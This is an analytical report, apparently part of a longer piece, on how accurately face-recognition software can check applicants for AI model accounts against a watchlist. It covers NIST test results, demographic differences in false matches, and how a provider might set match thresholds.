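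The leading algorithm wrongly flags one unlisted person in 1,000 when the gallery holds 10 million faces. If it follows the binomial model, its FMR is about one in 10 billion. With the scenario's watchlist of 10,000 faces, it would then produce about 10 false flags a month, and over 90% of its flags would be right. If its FPIR instead stays constant at the smaller gallery size, it would still flag one applicant in 1,000, producing 10,000 false flags a month, and 1% of its flags would be right. The published figure is compatible with both, and only a test at the provider's own gallery size can show which is correct.

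Most flags from a watchlist search could therefore be correct, given the best software and photographs as good as the police's. An AI provider may have neither. Entrust, for example, sells identity checks that use an algorithm from Onfido. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reported that the algorithm's latest version ranked 178th at matching visa and border photographs in the one-to-one test of January 2026, up from 289th. The ranking gives little indication of how much less accurate it is than the best algorithm, but it shows that an identity company does not necessarily use the top-ranked one.

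### Twins, siblings and mislabelled records

Any reasonable threshold would still produce some false flags. When Grother plotted the errors for 12 million police photographs, some pairs of supposedly different people scored as high as true matches. He attributes some of these to the police recording one person under two identities, in which case the software was right. The other pairs were twins or siblings.

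Siblings can get very high similarity scores. In a NIST example, an Idemia algorithm gave NIST's Mei Ngan and her sister a score that fewer than one in about 2 million pairs of strangers would reach (Busch, 2025, *Challenges for Face Recognition*). At a threshold set for an FMR of one in a million, the sisters would have matched.

About 0.7% of Americans are identical twins, according to Grother's figures, and the proportion is lower in East Asia and West Africa. At the American rate, a watchlist of 10,000 people would include about 70 identical twins. If 1% of their twins apply for accounts each month, the same rate as for listed people, the search will flag an innocent twin about every six weeks. Siblings and same-sex fraternal twins will add some more false flags. These numbers are negligible compared with 99,500 false flags, but noticeable compared with 10. As the software improves, relatives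 of listed people will make up a larger share of those it wrongly flags.

Labelling errors can hurt applicants too. If someone attaches the wrong photograph to a name on the watchlist, the person in the photograph will match it whenever she applies, and more accurate software will make that match more likely.

### From border photographs to selfies

Grother says face search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored picture is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited. He adds caveats, including one about twins. In the scenario, only 100 of the 10 million applicants are in the database. How far NIST's results carry over to a phone depends on image quality.

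The visa-like photographs in NIST's tests are taken with a dedicated camera and an attendant present, and the subjects face forward in good light without glasses. The border photographs are of medium quality and vary more in head position, cropping and exposure, so they are probably a better guide to selfies. They still differ from selfies because the border camera is fixed, whereas an applicant may be lying down and holding a phone at arm's length.

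Grother describes a "capture envelope", the range of conditions in which developers expect their software to work. The range for head position is narrow, at about 5 degrees of turn to the side, 5 degrees up or down and 8 degrees of tilt. Leading algorithms can identify people whose heads are well outside that range. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery of 12 million other people and searched with other photographs of himself. Ten algorithms ranked him first with a high score even when the search photograph showed him in full profile. The test used only one man's face, but the result is consistent with the general progress on difficult images.

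Grother also shows that, at a given threshold, the false non-match rate and the false match rate both rise as a head turns to the side. Two strangers can receive a higher similarity score when photographed from the side than from the front, so a bad photograph does not always make a false flag less likely. An app that accepts badly angled selfies to spare users a second attempt may therefore falsely match more of those users to the watchlist.

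Very low resolution has a similar effect. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognise low-resolution faces, notes that heavy blur or very low resolution can raise the FPIR. In one of Grother's examples, a face image of 32 by 24 pixels gets a high score against a picture of someone else. Phone cameras produce far larger images, so the problem is more likely to arise if the provider has filled its watchlist with faces cropped from video or group photographs, or if a search uses the small portrait on a scanned document.

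There is no standard factor for converting a NIST result into the rate for selfies, because the effect of poor photographs on false positives depends on the algorithm and NIST says that nobody has fully characterised it. Poor photographs also cause more misses. Critics say that NIST's test images are too ideal to predict performance in real life. NIST concedes that its images don't include every kind of defect, but answers that high false positive rates occur even with good photographs. FMRs also differ by sex, age and origin, so even a correct average would understate the risk for some applicants.

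A provider can measure its own false positive identification rate (FPIR) by running searches offline in bulk, as NIST suggests. Listed people are so rare that the provider should expect only one in a batch of 100,000 ordinary applicants, so nearly every flag is false and the share of applicants flagged is a good estimate of the FPIR. At the base setting, it would see about 1,000 flags. If it saw none, it could be fairly confident that the FPIR was below three in 100,000, which still allows up to 300 false flags a month. To show that most of its flags were right, it would need to search several hundred thousand faces.

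## Measuring which groups bear the errors

The calculations so far used the same false positive identification rate (FPIR) for every unlisted applicant. This is the chance that a search wrongly matches her to someone on the list. In practice, that chance depends on her sex, age and where she or her family comes from. In NIST's current tests, one algorithm wrongly matched about one in 500 women born in Eastern Europe and, at the same threshold, about two in five women born in East Asia. An overall rate averages across such groups, so it can look acceptable even when nearly all the false matches are in one group.

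NIST calls this kind of gap a demographic differential. It prefers the term to "bias", which statisticians, sociologists and engineers use in different senses.

### NIST's 2019 study

The 2019 study by Grother and colleagues was the first to measure these gaps in one-to-many search. The team ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from US government files on police bookings, visas, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings. Only the police files recorded race. For the other files, the team used country of birth as a stand-in for race and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

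False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than three. In one-to-one comparisons, the false match rate (FMR) was highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for East Europeans. Some algorithms from Chinese developers, however, had low FMRs for East Asian faces. Women's FMR was two to five times that of men. Among American police photographs, American Indians had the highest FMR.

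The study's evidence on searches was narrower, coming from three trials with police photographs of adults aged 20 to 40. One gallery held 800,000 each of white men and white women, another held 500,000 each of black men and black women, and the last held 800,000 men of each race. With many algorithms, the FPIR for black women was roughly ten times that for black men at the same threshold. NIST highlighted this result when it released the study because a false positive in a search can lead to a false accusation.

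Error rates should be compared across groups at the same threshold, because a real system normally uses one threshold for everybody and can't adjust it to the person in the photograph. According to Grother and colleagues, most academic studies instead set a separate threshold for each group so that all have the same false positive rate, and then compare the false negative rates. That method hides differences in false positives, the errors that harm unlisted applicants.

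### The current one-to-many test

NIST has since built a more international test. Its gallery contains 727,975 border-crossing photographs of 349,746 adults. NIST searches it with 858,098 photographs from application offices, only some of which show people in the gallery. It sorts everyone into eight groups by sex and region of birth. Eastern Europe includes Poland and Russia, for example, and West Africa includes Nigeria and Ghana. The groups differ greatly in size.

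| Region of birth | Women in the gallery | Men in the gallery |
|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 94,115 | 61,147 |
| South Asia | 63,412 | 64,094 |
| Eastern Europe | 27,994 | 17,188 |
| West Africa | 10,675 | 12,163 |

For each algorithm, NIST finds the threshold that gives East European women an FPIR of 0.002, or one in 500, and applies it to all eight groups. In one result it highlights, the FPIR for East Asian women is about 200 times this reference rate, so about 40% of searches for East Asian women who are not on the list wrongly return a match. In another, the FPIR for West African women is about 19 times the reference rate, or nearly 4%. In a third, no group's FPIR is more than three times the reference rate, so the highest is about 0.6%.

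These ratios describe individual algorithms, not face recognition in general. The threefold result must come from a different algorithm than the 200 and the 19, which may also come from different algorithms.

A 200-fold gap is unusually bad, but gaps of tenfold or more are common in the heat map NIST publishes for 38 algorithms. For about 30 of them, the rate at which searches for unlisted East Asian women returned another East Asian woman was at least ten times the reference rate. The typical figure was around 8%, or 40 times the reference. Only two algorithms kept all eight groups within about three times the reference rate. In June 2026, Grother highlighted a 44-fold gap in the same test.

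With most of the 38 algorithms, men had a lower false match rate than women from the same region, so East European women were not the group with the fewest false matches. NIST cites one algorithm that wrongly matched about one in 16 East Asian women but only about one in 1,300 East European men, an 80-fold difference.

### Separating the algorithm from the gallery

Part of the 200-fold gap arises because NIST's gallery holds 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women. An unlisted applicant has more chances of a false match when the gallery holds more people who resemble her. Per face in the gallery, the algorithm was roughly 60 times (200 ÷ 3.4) as likely to confuse two East Asian women as two East European women.

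For West African women, the correction widens the gap instead. The gallery holds only 0.38 times as many of them as of East European women, so a 19-fold gap in FPIR becomes about 50-fold per gallery face. Most of the large difference between the two results in NIST's table comes from who was in the gallery.

NIST makes a similar correction by dividing a group's FPIR by its number of gallery entries, and calls the result an implied FMR. For West African women, it reports an implied FMR about 60 times that of East European women with one algorithm and about four times with another. All these figures are approximate because they ignore false matches between groups. Counting people instead of photographs also adds a small error, since some people have several photographs in the gallery. The correction fails for algorithms that don't compare the probe with each gallery face separately.

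NIST warns that its table of false positive identification rates (FPIR) does not generalize to other galleries. The table is useful for comparing algorithms on the gallery NIST used and for showing that an algorithm treats groups unequally. To predict false positives on a provider's own watchlist, an assessor needs the false match rate (FMR) for each pair of groups and the demographic make-up of the list.

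### Who is searched, who matches whom and who is listed

NIST combines these in one formula:

number of false positives = who is searched × who matches whom × who is listed

The first term lists how many searches the operator runs for each group, and the last term lists how many gallery faces belong to each group. The middle term is a square table of FMRs, with a row and a column for every group. The diagonal cells show how often the software confuses two people from the same group, and the other cells show how often it confuses people from different groups.

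The FPIR for group i comes from going along its row, multiplying each FMR by the number of gallery faces in that column's group, and adding up the results:

FPIRᵢ ≈ FMRᵢ₁ × n₁ + FMRᵢ₂ × n₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of gallery faces in group 1, and so on. Multiplying FPIRᵢ by the number of searches for unlisted people in group i gives that group's false positives. The formula extends the earlier approximation, N × FMR, to several groups. NIST's technical note gives an exact version, which multiplies the chances of avoiding a match in each group and subtracts the product from one.

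In NIST's example, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The FMR is one in 100,000 between women, one in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. A woman's FPIR is 20,000 × 0.00001, or 20%. A man's is 80,000 × 0.0000001, or 0.8%. If the operator searches for 1,000 unlisted women and 1,000 unlisted men, it gets about 200 false positives for the women and 8 for the men. Women are a fifth of the gallery but account for 96% of the false positives. The FMR is 100 times higher for women than for men, but the FPIR is only 25 times higher because the gallery holds four times as many men.

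The example assumes no false matches between groups, which is nearly right for NIST's four regions. In NIST's heat map, false matches between groups are generally at least ten times rarer than those within a group. But NIST chose regions that are far apart and have had little recent migration between them, so neighbouring or mixed populations would probably produce more false matches between groups. NIST's technical note also mentions significant false match rates between males and females aged 12 to 20.

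According to the note, experts widely assume that strangers' fingerprints or irises are about equally likely to match, regardless of the groups the two people belong to. If so, every cell of the table has about the same value, and only the total size of the gallery matters. But people's faces resemble those of others of their own sex, age and ancestry, so the gallery's composition also affects each applicant's risk.

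### Watchlists concentrated in a few nationalities

Suppose an algorithm's FMR is one in a million between two people from the same group, whichever group that is, and zero between people from different groups. A provider uses it with a watchlist of 10,000 faces. If half the faces are from group A and half from group B, unlisted applicants from both groups have an FPIR of 0.5%. With the same algorithm but 9,000 faces from group A and 1,000 from group B, the rates are 0.9% and 0.1%, so unlisted applicants from group A are nine times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

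Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch called this the "watchlist imbalance effect" in a 2021 paper comparing theoretical estimates with measurements. It matters for sanctions lists, which contain many people from the sanctioned countries. An ordinary applicant from one of those countries has a higher risk of being falsely matched because the list contains more people who look like her.

The two effects multiply, so if the software is also ten times as likely to confuse two members of group A, their FPIR on the uneven list rises to about 9%, or 90 times that of group B. The effects can also partly offset each other. With the earlier figure of 60 per gallery face, East Asian women would still have the higher FPIR unless East European women outnumbered them on the list by more than 60 to one. A list of mostly Russian names could come close to that ratio, but a list drawn from many countries would not.

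NIST adds that the search algorithms that hold the FPIR steady as the gallery grows also show smaller differences between groups, a caveat it says the published papers on this effect leave out. For those algorithms, only a test with the actual watchlist will show how much imbalance matters. An assessor can still ask the provider for a summary of the sex, age and nationality of the people on its list. The summary reveals nobody's identity, and without it even a full table of FMRs can't show which applicants bear the errors.

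### What the ratios would mean for applicants

Suppose that a million people from each of several groups apply, and that the reference group has an FPIR of one in 10,000. Suppose also, as in the scenario, that one applicant in 100,000 is on the watchlist and that the search finds 95% of the applicants who are on it. The table applies NIST's highlighted ratios to the reference group's FPIR to show the scale of the effect.

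| Ratio to the reference group | FPIR | False flags per million applicants | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 300 | 3% |
| 19 | 0.19% | 1,900 | 0.5% |
| 200 | 2% | 20,000 | 0.05% |

These are illustrations rather than predictions, because the ratios come from NIST's gallery and a threshold that gives a reference rate of one in 500. A stricter threshold or a different list could make them larger or smaller.

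A flag is much weaker evidence against someone from a group with a high FPIR, even if the score and the threshold are the same. As the last column shows, about one flagged person in 11 is really on the list in the reference group, compared with about one in 2,100 in a group with an FPIR ratio of 200. Reviewers who treat all flags alike will therefore be too suspicious of the applicants whom the software wrongly flags most often.

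An average would hide these differences. If half the applicants belonged to the reference group and half to the group with 200 times its rate, the provider would measure an overall FPIR of about 1%, which matches neither group's rate. The second group would receive 99.5% of the false flags.

### Age

NIST's current one-to-many test covers only adults and doesn't break results down by age, so the evidence on age comes mainly from one-to-one comparisons. In 2019, Grother and colleagues found more false positives among children and the elderly than among the middle-aged. The effect was largest for the youngest children and oldest adults, and appeared across countries, photo sets and algorithms. In an annex to that study, women aged 65 to 99 often have the highest false match rate (NIST, 2019).

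Sex, age and origin can combine to produce very large gaps. NIST gives figures for an Innovatrics algorithm from March 2023 at a threshold meant to produce an overall FMR of about one in 33,000. The FMR was about one in 16,000 between two Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about one in 200 between two Kenyan women aged 20 or under. Between two Nigerian women over 65, it was about one in 72, more than 200 times the rate for the Polish men. A watchlist search would use a stricter threshold, so these rates don't apply directly to a gate, but they show how much a table with only eight groups can leave out. A provider could choose an algorithm with small gaps between regions and still wrongly flag many older women.

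The ages of listed people matter too, because most false matches occur between people of similar age. A list of politically exposed persons probably contains many older people, because reaching a prominent position takes time. Older applicants would then face both a higher FMR and more faces that could match them.

Age affects misses differently, as the high miss rates for old photographs of teenagers showed. Grother adds that men are generally easier to recognise than women, except in the teenage years, and that some algorithms are much better than others at recognising people who have aged since they were photographed.

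### Why misses and false positives have different causes

A poor photograph or a change in appearance usually causes a miss. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* describes two ways bad photography can affect one group more than another. A camera may underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and an operator who doesn't adjust the camera for very tall or short people will photograph their faces at an angle. Better lighting and cameras can reduce these gaps.

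The 2019 results fit this explanation. When Grother and colleagues compared good application photographs with each other, misses were so rare that group differences were hard to measure. In comparisons of application photographs with hurried border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had more misses. With the more accurate algorithms, the countries with the highest miss rates had two or three times the rate of the lowest. In police photographs, which follow a standard designed to work for all races, black people had the lowest miss rate. The team cautioned that this last result might have nothing to do with race, since the time between photographs could have differed by group.

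False positives come mainly from resemblance between faces, so better photographs do not remove them. According to NIST, an algorithm may give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group because its training data contained too few people from that group. For instance, an algorithm trained on few East Asian faces may not have learned the features that distinguish them.

The best evidence for the role of training data is that some Chinese algorithms do well on East Asian faces. This evidence is only suggestive, because Grother and colleagues did not study causes and had no access to the developers' training data. Good results for one group don't guarantee good results for others. In NIST's heat map, one algorithm kept the FPIR for East Asian women close to the reference rate but wrongly matched about 5% of South Asian women, 25 times the reference rate.

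Developers may not have tried to reduce the differences in false positive rates between groups. Grother and colleagues observed that NIST's tests mainly encouraged developers to reduce misses overall, and in 2019 NIST announced that it would start reporting results in a way that rewarded equal false positive rates. NIST now says some developers have since addressed the differences.

The software can also produce more false positives for one group than for others, but fewer misses. This happens if it generally gives higher similarity scores to photographs of that group, so that it matches strangers more often and misses fewer genuine matches. A study that measured only misses might conclude that the software favoured the group. When the software checks applicants against a watchlist, the gap in false positives normally matters far more to them, because almost none of them are on the list.

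### Two summary measures and what they hide

NIST condenses the eight rates into two numbers for each algorithm. An international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024, requires both.

The first measure is the highest group rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. For eight groups, the geometric mean is the eighth root of the product of the eight rates. One very large value affects it less than it would affect an ordinary average. If all groups have the same rate, the measure equals 1.

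The second is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income or wealth. It is the average gap in error rate between two different groups, divided by twice the average rate. It runs from 0, when all groups have the same rate, to 1, when one group has all the errors.

Both are useful for sorting a long table, but they can mislead. Suppose that algorithm A has an FPIR of 0.01% for seven groups and 2% for one, while algorithm B has an FPIR of 0.01% for four groups and 2% for the other four.

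| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with the high rate | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Highest rate ÷ geometric mean | 103 | 14 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.96 | 0.57 |

Algorithm B looks much fairer than Algorithm A by both measures, even though it wrongly flags 2% of unlisted applicants in four groups and A does so in only one. The measures compare each group's rate with an average, and the additional high rates raise that average. B does spread its errors over more groups, which the measures are meant to detect, but nobody is better off with B than with A.

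The measures also don't reflect the overall level of error, so an algorithm that wrongly flagged 10% of every group would get a perfect score on both. The measures don't identify the group with the highest rate or account for how many of its members apply. When NIST calculates them from FPIRs, they depend partly on the make-up of its gallery. An assessor should use them to shorten a list of vendors, then look at all eight rates.

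### The claim that the best algorithms show no difference

Defenders of face recognition often answer criticism by saying that differences in the best algorithms are "undetectable". Grother and colleagues used the word in the 2019 study, writing that some developers had supplied search algorithms with undetectable false positive differentials. They named Idemia, and listed NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks as having stable false positive rates. On many measures, the NEC algorithm was the most accurate they had tested. NIST said at the time that the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate.

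The claim is true of those algorithms in that test, which shows that face search does not have to produce large gaps. Some developers adjust the scores after the comparisons. If an applicant gets unusually high scores against many people in the gallery, the software can lower them all. This would plausibly help explain why NIST reports smaller differences between groups with some of these algorithms.

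The result is much weaker as a defence of any particular product. The trials compared only black and white Americans aged 20 to 40, in galleries of at least a million people. A 10,000-face watchlist gives the software far fewer faces from which to learn how an applicant's scores normally behave, and perhaps hardly any from her own group. Testing is needed to determine whether the adjustment still works with such a list. The result also provides no evidence about the same vendor's one-to-one software, which has no gallery to draw on.

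High accuracy doesn't guarantee equal rates across groups either. In his 2026 talk, Grother uses a December 2020 algorithm from the Chinese company CloudWalk to examine whether the most accurate algorithm is unbiased. Its FMRs were low for Chinese faces but still varied by country, sex and age. In the more recent heat map, which includes products from many well-known vendors, most of the 38 algorithms also show large gaps.

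The industry still makes this argument. In August 2026, Idemia said its algorithm ranked in the top tier for fairness in false positive identification. This is a point in its favour, but a customer also needs the rates behind the ranking, for the version it would buy.

### The criticism that NIST's photographs are too clean

The complaint that NIST's test images are too ideal dates from at least 2019, and an article in *Tech Policy Press* has since repeated it.

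NIST accepts that poor photographs can make misses more common in some groups than in others. Its reply that high false positive rates occur even with good photographs also applies to the gaps between groups. The 40% false positive identification rate (FPIR) for East Asian women came from searches with NIST's visa-like photographs.

This is a good reply to the claim that clean photographs have hidden the problem. It doesn't settle how large the gaps would be with selfies, since poor image quality may widen or narrow them. The critics are therefore right that an AI provider can't assume that a ratio from NIST's table applies to selfies.

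A provider that checks passports could break down the flags from an offline bulk test by group, because the passport states the holder's sex, date of birth and nationality. Grother recommends that operators watch for differences in their own false positive rates and find out who matches whom. A very large gap would show up in a small test. If the reference FPIR were one in 10,000, then 10,000 searches per group would produce about one false flag in the reference group and 200 in a group with 200 times its rate. Measuring a threefold gap would take about a million searches per group, which should produce roughly 100 flags in one group and 300 in the other. A provider that found such a gap could ask the developer to fix the algorithm, choose another algorithm, or raise the threshold for everyone, which would cause more misses.

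## Choosing the match threshold

Raising the threshold is the only remedy a provider can apply without a new algorithm or the developer's help. The search then wrongly flags fewer unlisted applicants, which lowers the false positive identification rate (FPIR). It usually also misses more listed people, which raises the false negative identification rate (FNIR). The number of additional misses for a given reduction in false flags depends on the software and the photographs, and is occasionally zero.

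### What a stricter threshold costs

Neurotechnology's algorithm missed five times as many people with a threshold as without one, but its FPIR fell from 100% to 0.3%. The FPIR without a threshold is 100% because every search returns somebody.

An operator also needs the points in between. The UK National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives them for software that scans crowds for the police. In 2022, 401 volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, about ten times each. The laboratory later ran the video through Corsight's software, both with and without the volunteers' photographs on a list of 180,000 faces. The table's last column converts the FPIR to the scenario of 10 million applicants a month and 10,000 listed faces, assuming that the FPIR is proportional to the length of the list.

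| Threshold | FNIR | FPIR with 180,000 faces | False flags a month in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.6% | 2.93% | 16,300 |
| 45 | 6.2% | 1.20% | 6,700 |
| 50 | 8.3% | 0.52% | 2,900 |
| 55 | 10.7% | 0.17% | 940 |
| 60 | 13.3% | 0.05% | 280 |
| 63 | 16.9% | 0.00% | None observed |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 cut the number of false alerts in the test from 48 to 2 but roughly doubled the miss rate. The last row shows zero alerts in about 4,000 walks, which is still compatible with 400 false flags a month in the scenario. The number could be higher, because repeated walks by the same person aren't independent tests. The miss rates are probably higher than a provider would see with selfies, because the volunteers were walking, and some wore sunhats and sunglasses.

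With better photographs, the trade-off can almost disappear. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) used still photographs of the same 401 volunteers, including 1,015 selfies, to search a similar gallery. True matches scored between 3,981 and 18,922. When the volunteer was not in the gallery, the best wrong match never scored above 3,051. Any threshold between 3,051 and 3,981 therefore produced no errors of either kind in 3,513 searches for listed people and 3,914 for unlisted people. An operator using a threshold of 2,343 would have had an FPIR of 1% and could have eliminated these false positives by raising the threshold into that range, without missing anyone.

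This is an impressive result, but the test included few people and almost no ageing, since the volunteers' photographs all date from 2022. The laboratory also left comparisons between a pair of identical twins out of the false positive analysis. The twins' scores against each other fell within the usual range for true matches, so no threshold could reliably separate them. On a real watchlist with old or poor photographs, the score ranges for true and false matches would probably overlap.

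### Why a vendor's default can mislead

Operators often use the threshold that the developer or supplier recommends, according to NIST. Ideally, the recommendation comes from a table of the expected FPIR at each threshold and gallery size. A single default can't account for the size of the customer's gallery. On Aware's scale, described earlier, a threshold of 4 gives one false match in 10,000 comparisons. That may be suitable for checking a selfie against a passport, but in a search of 10,000 faces it would wrongly flag about 63% of unlisted applicants. To reduce the FPIR to 0.01%, the provider would need a threshold of about 8.

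Even a well-calibrated default can produce too many flags. NEC's NeoFace software has a default threshold of 0.6, according to ID Tech. Computer Weekly reports that the National Physical Laboratory put the false match rate at one in 6,000 at this setting, with a watchlist of 10,000 faces. At that rate, a police camera that scans 30,000 people in a day would give about five false alerts, which a few officers could handle, but the AI provider in the scenario would get about 1,700 false flags a month.

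The FPIR at a given threshold also depends on the people in the photographs used for calibration. NIST warns that developers calibrate on internal trials whose mix of people may differ from the customer's, so false positives will be more common than expected if the customer's applicants and watchlist include many people from a group with a higher FPIR. In an annex to *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2019), NIST calibrated thresholds for an algorithm called anke-002 on white men aged 20 to 40, a baseline it chose arbitrarily. The FPIR was 3% at a threshold of 0.572, 0.3% at 0.622 and 0.03% at 0.688, so each small increase cut it tenfold. A customer told only that 0.688 means "three in 10,000" would not know that the figure described white men.

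Image quality can also shift the scores. In the Idemia test, the error-free range began at 3,052 for all the photographs, but at 2,751 for phone photographs that someone else took of the volunteer. The National Physical Laboratory therefore says that an operator may need to tune the threshold to its own images.

Vendors' advice may change for other reasons. *About Face*, by the US watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes how Amazon's guidance to police changed. Amazon first said that police should act only on matches at a 99% confidence threshold, and only after human review. When journalists reported that a police department used lower thresholds, an executive defended the practice, saying that people reviewed every lead. Amazon then went back to recommending 99%. A lower threshold can be reasonable when reviewers check every match, but a customer who copied Amazon's number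 without its conditions could have ended up with a very different system.

An assessor should ask the provider for the calibration table, the software version it applies to, and a description of the photographs behind it.

### Weighing false flags against misses

A provider can choose between thresholds by adding up the expected cost of both errors and picking the threshold with the lowest total:

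total cost = (cost of a false flag × unlisted applicants × FPIR) + (cost of a miss × listed applicants × FNIR)

Whoever sets the threshold only needs to decide how many false flags would be as bad as one miss, without giving either a monetary value. A stricter threshold is worthwhile if it avoids more than that number of false flags for each extra miss it causes.

Suppose a stricter threshold in the scenario cuts the FPIR from about 1% to 0.01%, sparing the provider about 98,500 false flags a month. Suppose also that misses rise from 5% to 15%, an invented figure, so that 10 more of the 100 listed applicants get through. The looser threshold is better only if one miss does more harm than about 9,850 false flags.

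The break-even point depends strongly on how many listed people apply, which the provider does not know. If only 10 apply each month, the higher threshold lets one more of them through, and that miss would have to do more harm than 98,500 false flags to justify the lower threshold. A provider that assumes everyone on its watchlist will apply will set the threshold too low.

In Corsight's figures, the trade-off between false flags and misses changes with the threshold. The table gives the number of false flags avoided for each additional miss when the provider in the scenario raises the threshold by one step.

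| Change in threshold | False flags avoided | Extra misses | False flags avoided per extra miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 45 | 9,600 | 1.6 | 6,000 |
| 45 to 50 | 3,800 | 2.1 | 1,800 |
| 50 to 55 | 1,900 | 2.4 | 810 |
| 55 to 60 | 670 | 2.6 | 260 |

The provider should choose a threshold of 55 if it thinks a miss is as bad as 500 false flags, and 45 if it thinks a miss is as bad as 5,000. These numbers are approximate because they rest on very few false flags at the higher thresholds, but diminishing returns of this kind are common. The first increases in a lax threshold remove many false flags and add few misses, while later increases remove fewer false flags and add more misses.

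A false flag does much less harm if a reviewer clears it in two minutes than if it ends in a refusal. The harm from a miss is smaller than it first appears, because it should include only what a correct flag would have prevented.

The people who set the threshold may be affected by only one of the two kinds of error. In September 2024, British police chiefs learned that their face search software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, then reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of fewer "investigative leads". DESIblitz, citing the Guardian, reports that the share of searches returning a potential match had fallen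 from 56% to 14%. That is a large loss for investigators, but the figure doesn't show how many of the lost leads were correct. The forces could count missing leads every day, while people wrongly suggested as matches had no part in the decision.

### Four ways to set the threshold

The cost rule adds up errors regardless of who suffers them. To compare policies that take this into account, suppose the provider wants an FPIR below one in 1,000, the limit that British police guidance suggests for live face recognition in most situations. The table below uses Corsight's results and only the thresholds in the first table. It assumes that applicants and listed people have the same mix of sex and ethnicity as the volunteers, and that the watchlist is as evenly balanced as the test gallery.

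| Policy | Threshold | False flags a month | Listed people missed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, set on the average | 45 | 6,700 | 6 |
| One threshold, set for the worst-affected group | 55 | 940 | 11 |
| Separate thresholds by group | 55 for Black women, 45 for everyone else | 3,200 | 7 |
| Two thresholds, with review between them | 45 and 60 | 280 above the upper one, 6,400 for review | 6, plus any that reviewers clear by mistake |

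A provider can set one threshold for everyone, based on the average FPIR. This keeps the system simple and catches more listed people, and groups with low FPIRs lose little. At a threshold of 45, the average FPIR is about one in 1,500, well within the limit, but the rate for Black women is about one in 360. They made up 15% of the volunteers and received about 30 of the 48 false alerts, a disparity the average doesn't show.

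**One threshold, set for the worst-affected group.** NIST recommends recalibrating for whichever group has the highest FPIR. At a threshold of 55, the rate for Black women falls to about one in 2,200, and every other group's rate is lower. No unlisted applicant is worse off than under the first policy. However, about five more listed people get in each month, which hurts the provider and anyone those people harm.

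This policy caps the worst rate but does not equalise the rates. It also depends on having tested the right groups, by age as well as by sex and region. If a group is small, chance alone can make its rate look the worst. At a threshold of 55, all the false alerts for the 60 Black women in the test came from one person, whom the software flagged on about half of her walks. The National Physical Laboratory classes the algorithm as equitable at this threshold because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. It acknowledges, however, that there were too few alerts to reveal any variation. The result is therefore poor evidence that the groups' rates are equal, which is a reason to run a larger test.

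A stricter threshold can also shift a gap between groups from false positives to misses. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluates the Cognitec software used in Britain's Police National Database. At a threshold of 0.8, the FPIR was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the software found 87% of the Black people it should have found, 91% of the white people and 98% of the Asian people. Essex Police (2026) also tell the public that changing the threshold can change the disparity between groups. At a watchlist gate, a miss benefits the listed person, so unlisted Black applicants would gain from a stricter threshold because they would face fewer false positives.

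**Separate thresholds by group.** In the example, raising the threshold only for Black women brings their rate within the limit while missing about one more listed person in 100, instead of five. Unlisted Black women get the same protection they would have under NIST's policy, but other unlisted applicants don't get the extra protection that a higher threshold for everyone would give them.

The provider must first decide which group each applicant belongs to. Software could guess from the face, but it would make mistakes, and some people don't fit any of the categories. A passport gives sex, age and nationality. But nationality doesn't reliably indicate ancestry in countries with a long history of immigration, so NIST leaves France, the UK and the US out of its regional groups. A listed person with two passports could present the one that leads to the higher threshold.

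Separate thresholds also raise legal objections. They treat people differently because of their race, sex or national origin, which discrimination law often forbids even when the aim is to equalise results. In 1991, the US Congress banned employers from using different cutoff scores by race or sex in employment tests. That ban doesn't cover AI accounts, but it shows how lawmakers have reacted to the same idea. The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that infer an individual's race from biometric data, and EU data protection law restricts the use of information about ethnic origin. A provider could argue that unequal thresholds correct a fault in its software, but it might well lose. Choosing a better algorithm would avoid the dispute.

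With two thresholds, the provider clears everyone who scores below the lower one, sends those who score between them to a reviewer, and acts at once on scores above the upper one. Review suits the cases NIST identified in 2019, in which a true match scores too low for software to distinguish it from a false one. With thresholds of 45 and 60, the reviewers would get about 6,400 unlisted applicants and 7 listed ones a month. Most people the software wrongly flagged would face a delay instead of an automatic refusal, though the delays would still fall mainly on groups with high false positive identification rates. The provider would have to pay for the reviews, and the benefit would depend on how accurate the reviewers were.

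The provider should choose the upper threshold as carefully as the lower one. With an upper threshold of 60, the software would flag 87 listed people and about 280 unlisted ones, so roughly three in four automatic refusals would be wrong. Unless the provider has evidence that nearly all matches above the upper threshold are right, it should use that threshold only to decide which cases a person examines first.

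### When the feared misuse is catastrophic

Some people would accept very many false flags if a listed person might use an AI model to help build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. An unlisted applicant who loses access is inconvenienced, perhaps seriously, whereas a catastrophe could kill thousands of people. On this view, a provider should set the threshold low and apologise to the people it wrongly stops.

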